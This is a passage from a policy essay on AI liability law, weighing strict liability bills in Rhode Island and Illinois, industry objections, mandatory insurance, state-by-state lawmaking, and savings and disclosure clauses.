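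The model bill exempts cloud providers and businesses that only use a model, which avoids the problem DuPont had. But it makes every developer that contributed to a model liable for the full amount. Currie and MacLeod's results suggest that such a rule can make companies less careful, because each may expect another to pay. The bill reduces this problem by letting a developer that pays recover money from the others according to their share of the blame.

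### The case against relying on lawsuits

TechNet opposed the 2026 Rhode Island bill in a letter to legislators, *HB 8052* (2026), arguing that injuries are hard to trace to a particular development decision because training data, later modifications and users' instructions all affect what a model does. This is a serious problem in negligence cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that AI companies' secrecy also makes liability harder to establish, and proposes better safety documentation. Audits like those in Illinois's SB 315 could supply some of it. The Rhode Island bill avoided much of the tracing problem, since victims would have to connect their injury to the model's conduct but not to a particular decision by its developer.

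TechNet also argues, mostly wrongly, that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety, because careful companies pay too. In the chlorine example, a $4 million test prevents $6 million of expected payouts, so the developer should still run it.

The objection about small developers is stronger. The 2026 bill would have applied to anyone who trained or fine-tuned a model, including a volunteer who released one for free. The 2025 bill avoided this with its $100 million threshold. But a threshold can exempt small companies with few assets, which may take more risks because they have less to lose from a lawsuit.

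Lawsuits are also slow. Currie and MacLeod report an average of six years between a medical injury and the settlement of the claim. Weil answers that a legislature can announce a rule before the first accident, so companies can respond immediately. Announcing the rule early helps only if companies expect to still exist, and be able to pay, when the case ends.

Other scholars would rely mainly on regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until regulators can do more, as Weil (2024) recounts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil replies that regulators must agree on the size of a risk before they can write sensible rules, while liability adjusts to the harm that occurs. Weil's argument is the stronger one for accidents that companies can pay for. For a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, somebody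 has to examine the model before its release. Under Weil's insurance requirement, an insurer would do this and issue a kind of license in place of the government.

### Whether insurers can do the job

That plan needs insurers who are willing to cover AI and able to judge its risks. New state laws could make those risks harder to judge. The law firm Wiley's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Minnesota proposal to let people sue for up to $1,000 in statutory damages per violation when a business doesn't disclose its chatbots. Many small claims like these, though, are easier to price than one catastrophe, because an insurer can learn from the early ones.

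Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Doctors' premiums depend on their specialty rather than their own record, so a careful doctor pays as much as a careless one. If insurers charged every frontier developer the same rate, mandatory coverage would help compensate victims but do little to prevent accidents. To preserve the incentive, insurers would need to inspect each developer's testing and charge more if it was poor.

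### Making safety policy one state at a time

States can try rules that Congress won't pass. Illinois has required outside audits, and another state could still adopt strict liability. Weil argues that strict liability creates less of a patchwork than other rules, because companies have no state-specific procedures to follow. They only have to make their models safe enough to be worth the possible payouts.

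But a small state's law barely changes those payouts. Rhode Island has about 0.3% of the US population, so its residents would suffer only about $1 million of the losses from a $300 million disaster spread evenly across the country. California's law could matter far more, because courts might apply it to careless work done there even when the victims live elsewhere.

State lawmaking also gives companies many chances to secure weak liability rules early. A company that loses in one state can try another, and a single success gives it a law to cite elsewhere. Future victims can't organize against such laws because they don't yet know they will be harmed. Before the first major accident, legislators can't easily estimate the consequences of a concession.

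Expiry dates would limit the damage from a bad bargain, but they should apply to liability shields and not to safety duties. If legislators let a shield expire, people regain the right to sue, but if they let an audit requirement expire, companies can stop hiring auditors. California's experience with tobacco shows that the law should also specify which rules apply to injuries that appear after the shield ends.

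Some proposals already include savings clauses. The Future of Life Institute's bill expressly preserves suits for negligence, product liability and fraud. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of a federal AI law preserves any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Adding that wording to the FRONTIER Act would settle most of the doubt about negligence suits under the act.

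Legislatures could also require sponsors to disclose who drafted a bill. Virginians learned only from reporters that Amazon had written their privacy law. But Cunningham openly called SB 3444 an OpenAI initiative, and critics could question the company about it within weeks. Lobbyists should have to disclose this too, since some legislators don't know where their bills came from. The requirement should also cover amendments, because a company can change who may sue by adding one sentence to someone else's bill.
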